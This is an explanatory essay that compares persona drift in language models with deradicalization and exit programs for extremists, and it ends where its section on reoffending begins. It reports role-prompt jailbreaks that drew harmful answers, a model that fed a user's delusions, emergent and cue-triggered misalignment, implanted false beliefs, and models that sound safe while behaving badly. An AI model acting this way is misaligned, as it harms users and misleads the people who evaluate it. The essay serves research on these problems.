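# What deradicalization programs can teach about restoring drifted language-model personas

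## What persona drift and deradicalization are

Persona drift occurs when a language model's behavior moves away from the character that its developers trained it to present or that a prompt specified. Deradicalization is a change in belief or identity through which a person gives up an extremist outlook. Engineers who deal with drift and practitioners who help people leave extremist groups have similar tasks, since both try to reverse a harmful change in behavior and keep it from recurring. How similar the tasks are depends on what has changed in each case and where the change lies.

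### How a model keeps a character

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses its weights and its context to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the context. The weights are billions of numbers set during training. The context is all the text the model has before it when it writes a reply: the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any notes or documents the software has retrieved. The model also computes intermediate numbers, called activations, which exist only while it processes text. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so only the context changes between replies.

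In the first stage of training, a model learns only to continue text. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of "The cat sat on the", which such a model would probably continue with "mat". Longer texts are harder to continue, such as the short story in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) about a woman who asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some representation of what both characters want. The paper calls the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas".

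A second stage, post-training, adjusts the weights on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares this to picking one character from an enormous cast and putting it center stage. That character, a helpful assistant, becomes the default persona, which the model shows when it isn't told to act differently. On this view, the assistant is still a character that the model writes, but it is now the usual one. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, but it would explain why drift happens, since the model can still produce the other characters after post-training.

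### What drift looks like

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure drift from a model's internal activations. They prompted three models to play 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for ordinary assistant replies. The difference is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it measures how close the model is to its default persona.

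In one of their case studies, a simulated user talks to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B about whether it is conscious. Its early replies are cautious: "I am not aware in the way you are." The user keeps pushing, and by the time they mention that family members are worried, the model is giving replies like "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." The model's position on the Assistant Axis fell as the conversation went on, although no one had told it to play another character.

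The cause of this drift is less settled than the example suggests. According to Understanding AI, each reply becomes part of the context, so one flattering answer makes the next more likely. But Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message predicted well where the next reply would land on the axis (it explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance) and predicted poorly how far that reply would move from the one before. They conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model already was. Both accounts may be partly right, because users also respond to what the model has just written.

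Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. In the simulated conversations of Lu and colleagues, which ran to at most 15 turns, help with coding and writing kept the models near their default, while therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI moved them away from it. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did find drift in coding, but in real sessions that were far longer. They copied the context at various points in one session of 9,643 agent steps, gave it to 23 models, and asked them unrelated questions. In a fresh chat, a model asked for its favorite programming language may say it has no preferences, but after the session it may answer Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like manner, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

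The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Lu and colleagues read activations after a few turns, in mid-sized open models with simulated users, whereas Ding and colleagues graded the wording of replies after hours of work. A preference for Python is also harmless. Drift makes harm possible but is not itself harm. In the role-play tests of Lu and colleagues, the "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from the default persona, but the demon produced more harmful answers.

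Ding and colleagues also define drift in a way that supports a comparison with people. They mean an observable change in how a model responds, relative to matched reference contexts, and they do not assume that the model has a lasting self that has changed.

### Two directions of drift

Qwen drifted away from its default persona, but much of the research on persona drift concerns the opposite movement, in which a model slides out of a persona an operator assigned and back toward its default. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, among them HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The characters faded, and they faded more when the user wanted tasks done than when the conversation was about the character. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire came to resemble those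 they gave without a character. They also refused more harmful requests, approaching their default rate, so this drift made them safer.

The change can also be abrupt. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated "Paul", a personal agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which suddenly stopped answering as Paul and referred to Paul as somebody else. This happened because the software around the model supplied the persona description only at the start of each session, while keeping the conversation history. In a reconstruction, 37 of 40 sessions showed at least one sign of failure when the description was not repeated, compared with none of 20 when it was. Without it, the agent tended to identify itself as Claude, the underlying model's default persona. Adding the description back restored the Paul persona in 10 of 10 sessions.

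Results from an experiment on one direction of drift do not automatically apply to the other, because training pulls a model toward its default persona. A reminder to be a helpful assistant works with that pull, while a reminder to be Paul works against it. Starting a fresh conversation with no system prompt would probably return the drifted Qwen to its default persona, but it would also remove the Paul persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares several kinds of reminder on a model that simulates a person with ADHD. Its results therefore concern assigned personas and would need to be tested separately on a default persona.

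### Where drift resides

Drift can sit in the current context, in saved memory or in the weights, and each place calls for a different remedy.

Qwen's drift existed only in the conversation's context. Its weights did not change during the conversation, so a new chat opened at that moment would have begun with the ordinary assistant. In such a case, clearing the conversation is enough to restore the assistant persona.

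Starting a new conversation is no longer enough to remove drift once an agent writes notes that later sessions read. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reproduces the character file of one such agent, which contains the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files _are_ your memory." If a drifted session writes to files like these, a new conversation loads the drift too, and somebody has to find and remove the bad entries.

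Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, shows that an agent's memories can preserve a changed style after its self-description is corrected. The agent's original self-description called for careful answers that admit uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories under it, and then restored the original. A judge model scored the decisive style at 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 after the swap, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, or about two-thirds. The experiment used only five test tasks and one model family, so it shows that the effect can occur but gives little evidence of how common or how large it usually is.

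Drift in the weights changes a model's default persona. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after a model is trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code. Every new conversation starts from the altered weights, so clearing the conversation or cleaning the memory won't help. Developers have to retrain the model or return to an earlier copy. OpenAI reports that a small amount of further training can reverse the change.

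Drift in one of these places can also spread to the others. A drifted conversation can leave a note in memory, and the behavior that results can end up in training data. Tallam describes this as a ratchet in which surface corrections achieve less the longer they are delayed.

Engineers have four main remedies for persona drift. A context reset restarts the model without the earlier conversation. Reinjection inserts the system prompt or persona description again mid-conversation. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations to change its behavior, and a lighter form, activation capping, corrects activations only when they leave a set range. Retraining changes the weights with new examples. Steering differs from the other three because activations store nothing from one session to the next. It can keep behavior stable while engineers apply it, but it doesn't remove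 old notes or reverse earlier changes to the weights.

### Leaving violent extremism

Researchers who study violent extremism define radicalization in different ways. Clutterbuck, in *Deradicalization Programs and Counterterrorism*, describes it as a process in which people develop a mindset over time that can raise their risk of engaging in violent extremism or terrorism. *A public health approach to understanding and preventing violent radicalization* defines it more widely, as growing commitment to an extremist political or religious ideology, and uses a separate term for involvement with a violent movement.

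For the way back, *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs*, a review of work with people already involved in violent extremism, collects three definitions:

- Disengagement is a change of behavior: a person withdraws from violence or from an extremist group, whatever that person still believes.
- Deradicalization is a change of mind, in which the person abandons an extremist identity and worldview.
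- Reintegration means re-establishing positive social, economic, family and community ties.

Usage is looser than this, and Clutterbuck complains that "deradicalization" has become a catch-all. EXIT-Deutschland, a German organization that helps people leave extremist groups, published a summary of European exit strategies (2019) that ties deradicalization to reintegration and treats disengagement as the more modest aim of dissuading people from violence. A program with "deradicalization" in its name may therefore aim to change participants' conduct, change their beliefs or help them find a new place in society, and specialists disagree about which of these it should aim for.

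An exit program helps people leave an extremist group or move away from violence. *Socio-psychological factors involved in measures of disengagement* contrasts this work with prevention, which addresses the "entry" phase, when a person becomes interested in an extremist ideology or joins a group. The Confederation of European Probation (CEP) names Back on Track as the best-known European exit program. The Danish Prison and Probation Service started it in 2012 to address crime connected with right-wing, left-wing or religious extremism, and it centers on mentoring. CEP cites a 2016 count of around eighteen rehabilitation and reintegration programs for violent extremists, so there are few from which to learn what works.

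Drift away from the default persona resembles radicalization more than drift in the other direction does, because its remedy tries to undo a departure. Paul's case has no obvious counterpart in an exit program. If anything, it resembles that of a recruit who drops the group's role once the group stops reinforcing it.

### Two separate literatures

That last match is inferred from the definitions, as are many of the parallels between the two fields. No study appears to test the comparison as a whole, so it has to be assembled from two separate literatures. Two papers come close to making it, each from a different direction.

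Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, apply the term "radicalization" directly to models. They define it as a process in which beliefs become progressively more extreme, often with a growing willingness to endorse or commit violence. One model played a person built from a real survey respondent's attributes, and another spent 30 turns trying to make one of that person's beliefs more extreme. All six measures, from the belief's importance to willingness to go to war for it, rose compared with a neutral conversation, and they rose further when the belief already mattered to the simulated person. This use of the term is a little loose, since the beliefs included such things as the benefits of spending time outdoors. An exit program would start with the radicalized agent, but Seckin and colleagues leave challenging it with counterarguments to future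 research. They add that AI agents are not models of humans.

Fukui (2026), a psychiatrist who has treated sexual offenders for more than twenty years, observes in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that some of them learn to express remorse and write fluent relapse-prevention plans while their conduct stays the same. The paper likens this to models that, when instructed to behave safely, say safe-sounding things while their group behaves badly. In simulated groups of ten agents, giving more agents such instructions reduced an index of bad group behavior in English and raised it in Japanese, though a follow-up found that the Japanese reversal depended on the model. Fukui writes about offender treatment, not deradicalization, and the agents had their instructions from the start, so the simulations did not test repairing a drifted persona. The clinical observation is still the closest thing in print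 to a warning against judging a restored model by how it talks.

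## Stopping the behavior and changing the belief

Terrorism researchers have disagreed for years about whether a program should try to change what people do or what they think. Offenders who learn to sound reformed while behaving as before raise this question.

### Two kinds of change

Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?*, define disengagement as a change of role that usually reduces a person's part in violence. The person need not leave the movement, so a bomber who becomes a fundraiser could count as disengaged. Rabasa, Pettyjohn and colleagues (2010) reject this definition in *Deradicalizing Islamist Extremists*, a study for the research organization RAND, because active supporters still enable other people's violence. For them, disengagement requires both refraining from violence and leaving the group.

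Deradicalization is harder to define. Horgan and Braddock say that it implies a change in thinking, but they define it by its result, a commitment to violent extremism so reduced that the person is no longer at risk of taking part in violence. They doubt that the word suits deradicalization programs. The five they examined shared only one clear aim, to make a return to terrorism less likely, so they prefer to call such programs "risk reduction" initiatives.

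People can also change their beliefs without changing their behavior. In TRAD's *Interview with Dr. John Horgan* (2025), Horgan points out that some members lose faith in the cause but have no chance to get out. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, similarly found in a review of research since 2017 that disagreeing with a group is not enough to make people leave unless they also see a safe and permanent way out.

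RAND restates the distinction in terms of rational choice, in which people pursue objectives under constraints. This version is the easiest to apply to machines. Deradicalization changes the objectives, while disengagement changes only the incentives to act on them, for instance when the police become more effective or a government pays people to stop. The two can produce identical conduct for years, and the difference shows only when the police leave or the payments end.

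### Which one to aim for

One argument for settling for disengagement, which RAND attributes to skeptics, is that beliefs may be abhorrent but only actions hurt other people. Actions are also easier to check than beliefs. In Yemen, religious scholars debated with imprisoned militants, and those who renounced violence were freed. Horgan and Braddock ask how anyone could tell the prisoners whose beliefs had changed from those who simply wanted to go home.

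People also seem able to stop offending without changing their beliefs. Northern Ireland released paramilitary prisoners early under the 1998 peace agreement without requiring them to deradicalize. Of 450 people released, 20 lost their release licenses, 16 of them after arrests for terrorist-related activity. Horgan and Braddock cite this as roughly one-fifteenth of the reoffending rate for ordinary prisoners there. They suspect that members of groups on ceasefire carried out some shootings and assaults by proxy, so the true figure may be higher. The released prisoners were also still constrained, because the authorities could send them back to prison and the groups' leaders had reason to enforce the ceasefire.

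Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Horgan interviewed dozens of former terrorists and, according to RAND, concluded that they had stopped engaging in terrorism without truly giving up their outlook. According to an article on the website Radicalisation Research, attitudes predict behavior less well than one might expect, so work on ideology may misdirect scarce resources. UnHerd (2021) reports that official British programs have moved toward disengagement. It quotes Jonathan Hall, who reviews the country's terrorism laws, as calling it "perilous" to try to change beliefs.

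RAND nevertheless leans toward deradicalization, at least for Islamist extremists. Someone who stopped because it benefited them may start again when the benefits end, and a change of belief creates a further barrier to returning. RAND argues that this matters more for Islamists because they regard their ideology's tenets as religious duties and may respond less to rewards. It also warns that an unchallenged ideology can keep attracting recruits after a particular group has faded.

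Some evidence links beliefs to relapse. In *Returning to the Fight* (2021), Altier, Boyle and Horgan analyzed 185 cases of involvement in terrorism from 87 autobiographies. People with radical beliefs, or with ties to others involved in terrorism, were more likely to return to terrorism. Marriage, children and jobs did not commonly protect them in the short term, once the analysis took beliefs and ties into account. Sageman (2021), in *On Recidivism*, objects that the sample is unrepresentative and cannot support a general recidivism rate of 64.6 percent. Horgan told TRAD that terrorist recidivism is very low, for reasons nobody quite understands.

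Sageman's objection weakens the rate more than the finding about beliefs, because that finding compares people within the sample. But people who write memoirs may also be unusual in how their beliefs relate to relapse, and even a real link would not prove that changing the belief prevents relapse. Another article on Radicalisation Research finds no convincing evidence that it does.

In practice, the choice between stopping the behavior and changing the belief is less stark than the debate suggests. CREST's *A Guide to Deradicalisation & Disengagement Programming* makes disengagement the overall goal and treats a change of attitude as one of several routes to it, alongside new social ties and better ways of meeting personal needs. Disengagement can also come first and lead to a change of belief. RAND lists three ways this might happen: people keep to the new rules out of habit, they adjust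 their views to fit how they now live, or they talk themselves into new views while justifying their conduct. By contrast, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes two earlier prison schemes whose participants had already decided to change when they applied.

On this evidence, disengagement is the better immediate goal, but RAND's worry about relapse still applies. When behavior improves, one can ask what is preventing the old behavior and what would happen if that went away. None of this work was about language models, but engineers can ask the same questions about a model without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

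### What would count as belief in a model

For the comparison to cover deradicalization as well as disengagement, "belief" needs a testable definition. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for facts. A model believes an implanted fact to the extent that it uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents what it learned in ordinary training.

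Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their running example is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). In one condition, they put the fact in a persuasive system prompt. In another, they trained the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the fact, mixed with ordinary web text. Both methods led the model to use the false fact in related work, such as writing code for a smart oven.

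The difference appeared when the researchers told the model to answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted model often abandoned the fact, while the trained model mostly kept it, except where it contradicted basic knowledge. The trained model could also be inconsistent. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the same claim as false when asked to criticize a text.

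A prompt can have deeper effects if training prepares the model for it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, with a tag before each document that stated the fact. They then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9 percent in the original model to 86 percent after training on 10,000 facts. When the original model went along with a fact, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. The trained model still abandoned the facts more easily when challenged than models trained on a single fact did.

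Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not naming its source. This brought it closer to a model trained on the fact itself, but they acknowledge that training against the measure makes the measure harder to trust. A prison program has the same problem if it coaches participants to give the answers its release panel wants to hear.

Both studies concern facts, and a persona is more than a set of facts, but the criteria carry over fairly naturally. A deeply held persona would show up in unrelated tasks and survive a challenge, and the model's activations would resemble those of its default persona. A persona that exists only in the context would probably fail at least the challenge, as the prompted facts did. Experiments on what moves a model along the Assistant Axis, the direction that measures closeness to the default persona, partly test this.

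### What moves a model along the Assistant Axis

In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues saw models drift during therapy-like and philosophical talk, but not during coding or writing help. The conversations covered a fair range of users, with five user characters per domain and 20 topics per character, for 100 conversations in each of the four domains. The three models they studied had no system prompt, and all three showed the same pattern regardless of which of three frontier models played the user.

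The domain is only a rough guide, because what matters is the kind of message. Requests for a bounded task, a technical explanation, an edit or a practical how-to kept the models near their default. Four kinds of message moved them away from it:

- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings, for instance by complaining that it is "still hedging";
- demanding that it describe what its experience is like;
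- asking for writing in a particular voice;
- confiding something painful.

The effect of writing help on the persona therefore depends on the request. Asking for a draft with fewer buzzwords keeps the persona in place, while asking for a rougher, more ironic one with a hint of spiritualism shifts it.

Lu and colleagues found that a user's latest message predicts the reply's position on the axis but hardly predicts the change from the previous reply. They converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that capture a text's meaning, and fitted a regression. R², the share of variance explained, was at least 0.53 for the position but only 0.10 for the change.

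These figures are consistent if each message sets the model's position largely regardless of where it was before. The change in position then depends as much on the previous message, which the regression did not include, as on the current one. If each message instead pushed the model a certain distance from its existing position, the message should predict the change well.

Suppose, for illustration, that the latest message explains 65 percent of the variance in position, the rest is random noise, and the effects of consecutive messages correlate at 0.5, since people seldom change the subject completely. The latest message would then explain (0.65 × 0.5²) / (2 × 0.65 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.35) ≈ 0.12 of the variance in the change. The numerator is the variance in the change that the latest message predicts, and the denominator is the total variance in the change. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess,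 so the close match with 0.10 is weak evidence, but the calculation shows that a low figure for change is to be expected if the latest message largely determines position.

### Situation or conviction

So far, drift looks like a response to a situation rather than a conviction that builds up. A case study by Lu and colleagues supports this. A user began by telling Qwen to play an information broker who helps people trade on inside information, and Qwen's position on the axis started far from its default. It fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, it returned to the normal range, although the instruction to play the broker was still in the context and the user had not argued with the broker or challenged its values.

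However, the recovery was incomplete. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns. This was an improvement, because it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but in the other half it did not refuse even though the axis looked normal.

Lu and colleagues also caution that the user's message depends on the conversation before it. A user whom the model has just called a pioneer of a new kind of mind will reply differently from one who has just received a cautious answer. The regression attributes the whole effect to the user's latest message, even when the model's earlier replies prompted that message.

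To separate the effect of the history from that of the latest message, one would have to keep the message fixed and vary the history. Ding and colleagues did something close to this when they compared a long coding session with filler text, and their result suggests that the history has some effect of its own.

An experiment on harmful answers raises the same issue. Lu and colleagues combined 275 role prompts with 10 unrelated questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the default persona, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations (r) were moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52, and account for 15 to 27 percent of the variance. Openings near the assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers. But the role prompt was still in the context at the second turn, and it could have caused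 both the distance and the harm. The correlation is therefore useful for spotting risk, but it does not show that the model carried a conviction from one turn to the next.

Drift within a conversation is best understood as a matter of situation, if the situation includes the whole context and not only the latest message. The model's susceptibility to drift lasts beyond the conversation. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the default persona, and that loose tie is a property of the weights. Unlike a person who leaves an extremist meeting with memories and loyalties, the model retains nothing from the conversation unless some software saves it. But it will respond in much the same way when somebody sends it similar messages again.

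If this is right, engineers can change what a drifted model is responding to, or make it less responsive, without persuading it of anything. The evidence comes from simulated users and three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. None of the models reasoned at length before answering; Qwen can, but the researchers switched that mode off. Larger models that do reason first may behave differently.

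### Four cases

Four cases show how far the human distinction carries over to models.

Suppose a model has drifted, and engineers cap its activations while the drifted conversation is still in its context. The cap keeps the model from moving too far from its default persona, so its replies should improve. But everything that caused the drift is still there, so if the engineers lifted the cap, the next reply would probably drift again. This is disengagement in RAND's sense, because only a constraint has changed. It most resembles what Horgan calls involuntary disengagement, in which capture leaves a person no choice.

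Lu and colleagues did not test this exact case. They kept the cap on throughout the replayed conversations, so the model read its own restrained replies instead of drifted ones. Engineers also could not take a normal reading on the Assistant Axis as evidence that the persona would stay in the normal range without the cap, because the cap itself holds the reading there.

Neither disengagement nor deradicalization describes a model that restarts with an empty context. A disengaged person may still hold the old outlook, while a deradicalized person has given it up. If the drift existed only in the conversation, the model has no drifted outlook to keep or give up after a reset. But it is no less likely than before to drift when similar messages arrive. Exit programs have no equivalent to a reset, because people remember.

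The distinction fits best in cases of conditional misalignment, where retraining removes harmful behavior from ordinary conversations but the behavior returns when the prompt contains certain cues. Such a model resembles a militant who has stopped fighting for practical reasons and may take up arms again when circumstances change. The resemblance does not extend to motive, because a militant may be waiting for an opportunity, while the model need not be hiding anything between cues. The gravity example from Slocum and colleagues shows that training can produce a response in one setting and its opposite in another without any deceit.

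This case also weakens the argument that behavior is the safer goal because people can observe it. They can observe it only in the situations they think to check. Testers who use only ordinary prompts will see a well-behaved model and may conclude that the repair went deeper than it did.

A model that voices a villain in a story without giving any harmful help is the opposite case. Its tone may be far from the default persona, but there is no harmful conduct to stop. The skeptics' point that only actions hurt people applies fully here, and a defense that reacted only to distance from the default would spoil the story without preventing any harm. The earlier comparison of "angel" and "demon" personas showed that two characters can be equally far from the default and differ greatly in the harm they do.

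The villain still deserves some attention, because users can get harmful answers by asking a model to play a role. Lu and colleagues tested prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence. These drew harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the questions alone. Evaluators should check whether the character's lines would help somebody do harm outside the story. A model can play a role without giving that help. With its activations capped, Qwen would still play the information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or pointed the user to ethical alternatives.

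## What programs for people do and how well they work

Most exit programs combine mentoring and practical help with some discussion of ideology, and adjust the mix to each person. This suits the many ways people come to leave a group, but it makes it hard to tell which part helps, or whether the program as a whole does.

### From referral to aftercare

Many programs use case management, an approach familiar from social work and health care, in which staff assess a person, plan services for them and follow their progress until they leave the program. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into six stages: identification, assessment, planning, delivery, monitoring and exit.

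A program first has to find its clients. Teachers, police officers and other front-line workers may refer somebody they worry about, relatives may bring a family member, and some people ask for help themselves. In prisons, a terrorism conviction usually identifies the client. Outside prisons, many referrals are dropped early. Channel, the British program for people at risk of radicalization, received 6,406 referrals in the year to March 2022, and 23 percent reached the panel of agencies that formally assesses cases.

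At the assessment stage, police, probation, health and other services share what they know about the person, often at a case conference. Many programs also use a structured checklist. Britain's Extremism Risk Guidance (ERG22+), for example, has 22 indicators covering a person's engagement with a group or cause, intent to cause harm and ability to do so. Most of these checklists guide the assessor's judgment rather than replace it with a score, so the result depends a good deal on who fills them in.

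The assessment should lead to a plan with goals and services for that person. Services can include job training, psychological treatment, religious advice, childcare and speech therapy. Dutch clients can draw on up to 50 kinds of services. PRISM, an Australian program for prisoners, may start this work two years before a prisoner's earliest release date.

Mentors provide much of the support, and in some programs they also help assess the client and write the plan. Nobody knows how often mentoring succeeds, but *Prison-based interventions targeting violent extremist detainees* (Basra, 2022), a review of 34 studies, cites British and Dutch research suggesting that mentors' work depends on trust, which grows with time spent together.

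How well religious or ideological dialogue works depends heavily on who leads it. In Malaysia, some detainees knew more theology than the clerics who came to correct them, and the discussions turned to politics. Indonesia invited three prominent clerics from the Middle East to give a three-hour course in two prisons. The prison service called it a success, but researchers who interviewed the detainees found no apparent effect.

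In Egypt, by contrast, the leaders of the militant Islamic Group renounced violence in 1997 and spent the next five years touring prisons to persuade their followers to do the same. The tours may have helped many of them disengage. But the authorities also stopped executions and torture and improved family visits, so the prisoners were responding to more than arguments.

Work and family support are meant to give people a life to return to. Relatives often seem willing to help. When the organizers of a program in Adana, Turkey, approached the families of imprisoned militants, 316 of 326 nationalist families took part, as did 73 of 74 left-wing families and 19 of 24 jihadist ones. Some may have feared the consequences of refusing. In some cases, the family is a source of risk. Fourteen practitioners interviewed for *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs* also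 wanted the work to reach schools and employers, so that society would be less likely to reject the person.

Aftercare varies widely. PRISM and the Dutch program Forsa continue to support former clients. EXIT Sweden offers no formal aftercare, though its staff may choose to stay in touch. Yemen's prison debates are often cited as a warning against neglecting aftercare. The government released about 500 militants in the early 2000s, then monitored them little and failed to deliver much of the help it had promised. It ended the program in 2005 because so many had returned to militancy. Better aftercare might have prevented some of them from returning, though some of the prisoners had probably never changed their minds.

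### Three contrasting programs

EXIT Sweden works with people who are leaving the far right and lets them come forward themselves. Former clients can become "client-coaches", who support newer clients while continuing their own rehabilitation. The program's task is probably easier than that of a compulsory program, because its clients have already taken a step toward leaving.

Not all European programs are voluntary. French authorities require most participants in a program called PAIRS to attend for 3, 10 or 20 hours a week. Staff take them to museums and the countryside, partly to see how they behave outside an interview room. An evaluation criticized PAIRS for having no common standard for measuring participants' progress.

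Saudi Arabia's Mohammed bin Nayef Counseling and Care Center, which opened in 2007, relies much more on religious authority and family obligation. In a 12-week program, clerics teach ten courses on subjects such as jihad and relations with non-Muslims, alongside art therapy, recreation and psychological sessions. The center has at least 150 clerics and scholars to draw on and chooses those who can talk to a detainee like a brother. The state also pays the families of convicted terrorists. On release, the detainee and the head of the family publicly pledge to renounce violence, which gives relatives a stake in how the detainee behaves afterward.

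Saudi authorities said that about 1,400 of some 3,000 early participants renounced their beliefs and were released, and that police rearrested only 1 to 2 percent of them for security offenses. No outsider has verified these figures. In 2010, the Saudi interior ministry said that 25 of 120 former Guantánamo detainees who had completed the program had returned to terrorist activity, a much higher rate.

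Sri Lanka set up its program in 2009, after the army defeated the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE, or Tamil Tigers), who had fought for a separate Tamil state. Rehabilitation centers held nearly 11,700 people. The state kept frontline leaders elsewhere because it assumed they would undermine the others' progress. The program lasted two years and covered education, job training, therapy, family and cultural life, religion, recreation and return to the community. Detainees could learn to read, study Sinhalese (the majority's language) or train for work available in their home regions. Staff called them "beneficiaries", and those who completed the program could receive a presidential pardon.

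### The Sri Lankan study

Webber, Kruglanski and colleagues studied this program through two comparisons in *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, which Basra calls the most authoritative work of its kind.

In one comparison, the researchers followed 601 detainees, 490 in the full program and 111 in a minimal version that offered only recreation, family contact and meditation. After a year, extremist attitudes had fallen significantly, and they had fallen more among those in the full program. In the other, the researchers compared people who had finished the program with Tamils who had never belonged to the LTTE. The graduates reported significantly less extreme attitudes, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, gender, income and marital status.

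They explain this by personal significance, the sense that one's life matters. People who lose that sense want to restore it, and a violent group offers a way to do so. Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* describes how a gun and a cause suddenly give somebody with few prospects a purpose. If this is right, a program can help by offering another source of significance, such as a trade, an education or respectful treatment.

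The theory predicts that the full program will do better, because the minimal version had no schooling or job training, and participants did report a greater sense of significance. But the full program also added therapy, religion and other activities, so the result fits any theory in which more help does more good. The theory also doesn't explain why many people with the same risks never turn to violence. Jugl, Lösel and colleagues (2021) make this point about research on risk factors in general in *Psychosocial Prevention Programs against Radicalization and Extremism*.

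The sharpest criticism of the study comes from *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program*, an article on the Tamil advocacy site Sangam. It reports that center staff were present while the researchers collected data, and that an incriminating answer could have endangered a detainee. It also cites United Nations and civil society reports of torture and sexual violence in the centers, and links two of the study's authors to the program.

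Sangam also doubts that the detainees were all extremists. Witnesses said that officials in the internment camps had told people to declare themselves as members if they had spent "even a day" with the LTTE. The government counted only 1,351 of the detainees as having been leaders or extensively involved in operations. If Sangam is right, the study may show how conscripts and hangers-on respond to a program but reveal much less about committed militants.

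Fear of the guards could have lowered everybody's scores, but would not by itself explain why those in the full program improved more. They may, however, have spent more time with staff and learned better what the staff hoped to hear. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because assignment wasn't random. In the comparison with other Tamils, many former detainees had to report regularly to the authorities and received unannounced home visits, so they had more reason than their neighbors to give moderate answers.

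The LTTE's defeat may explain much of the overall fall in extremism, because released detainees had no armed movement to rejoin. It cannot explain the difference between the full and minimal groups, since it affected both alike. According to *Why People Enter and Embrace Violent Groups*, the LTTE's fighting force was gone but its overseas networks survived, so the cause had not disappeared completely. Webber and colleagues thought that such programs might work less well while an extremist organization is still active.

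### What the reviews found

Lewis and colleagues prepared their review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programs. In August and September 2022, they searched academic databases and other sources for studies in seven languages from 2000 onward, and they kept following citations and asking experts until early 2023. They found no studies that met their standard for evidence of effectiveness, which required random assignment or another design strong enough to separate a program's effect from other causes.

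That result covers only the tools and procedures of case management, such as risk assessment and case conferences. Lewis and colleagues left particular services, such as religious mentoring, to other reviews. They also examined eight reviews of work on other kinds of violence, where evaluation has a longer history. The evidence there was mixed too, including on mentoring.

They did find 47 studies of how programs operate. Cooperation between agencies was the most common theme, appearing in 34 of them, and 23 pointed to the value of staff expertise. Seventeen described problems with resources, and 17 found that focusing too much on risk got in the way. Only five studies looked at planning, so it is unclear whether assessments shape the plans that are supposed to be based on them. Some staff were reluctant to close cases and had trouble monitoring clients afterwards.

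Findings like these can help a program run smoothly, but the help it delivers may still change nothing. In *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions*, a later summary of the review, Lewis and Marsden (2025) conclude that effectiveness is still poorly understood because robust impact evaluations are missing. Such evaluations are difficult partly because researchers don't agree on which outcomes to measure and rarely know how many people would have reoffended without the program. Withholding help from some people to create a control group also raises ethical and security concerns, and governments restrict access to the data.

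Programs also make it harder to judge whether they work. Maiberg (2026) reports in *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?* that only about half of practitioners use standardized tools or set criteria to assess progress. A terrorism scholar told her that people who claim success "either lie or simply do not know what they are talking about". Even published accounts often describe the treatment in too little detail for others to repeat it.

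Jugl and colleagues report a more encouraging result, but they accepted weaker designs and included prevention programs as well as exit programs. They found nine usable evaluations among 14,020 records, with a positive average effect of 0.50, conventionally considered medium-sized. Only one of the nine was a randomized trial. Some of the programs were nothing like an exit program. One was a 100-minute lecture for students in Pakistan, and another was a weekend course for 21 people in Britain. An average over such programs is weak evidence about whether a mentor can help a convicted terrorist leave a movement.

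### How many people reoffend

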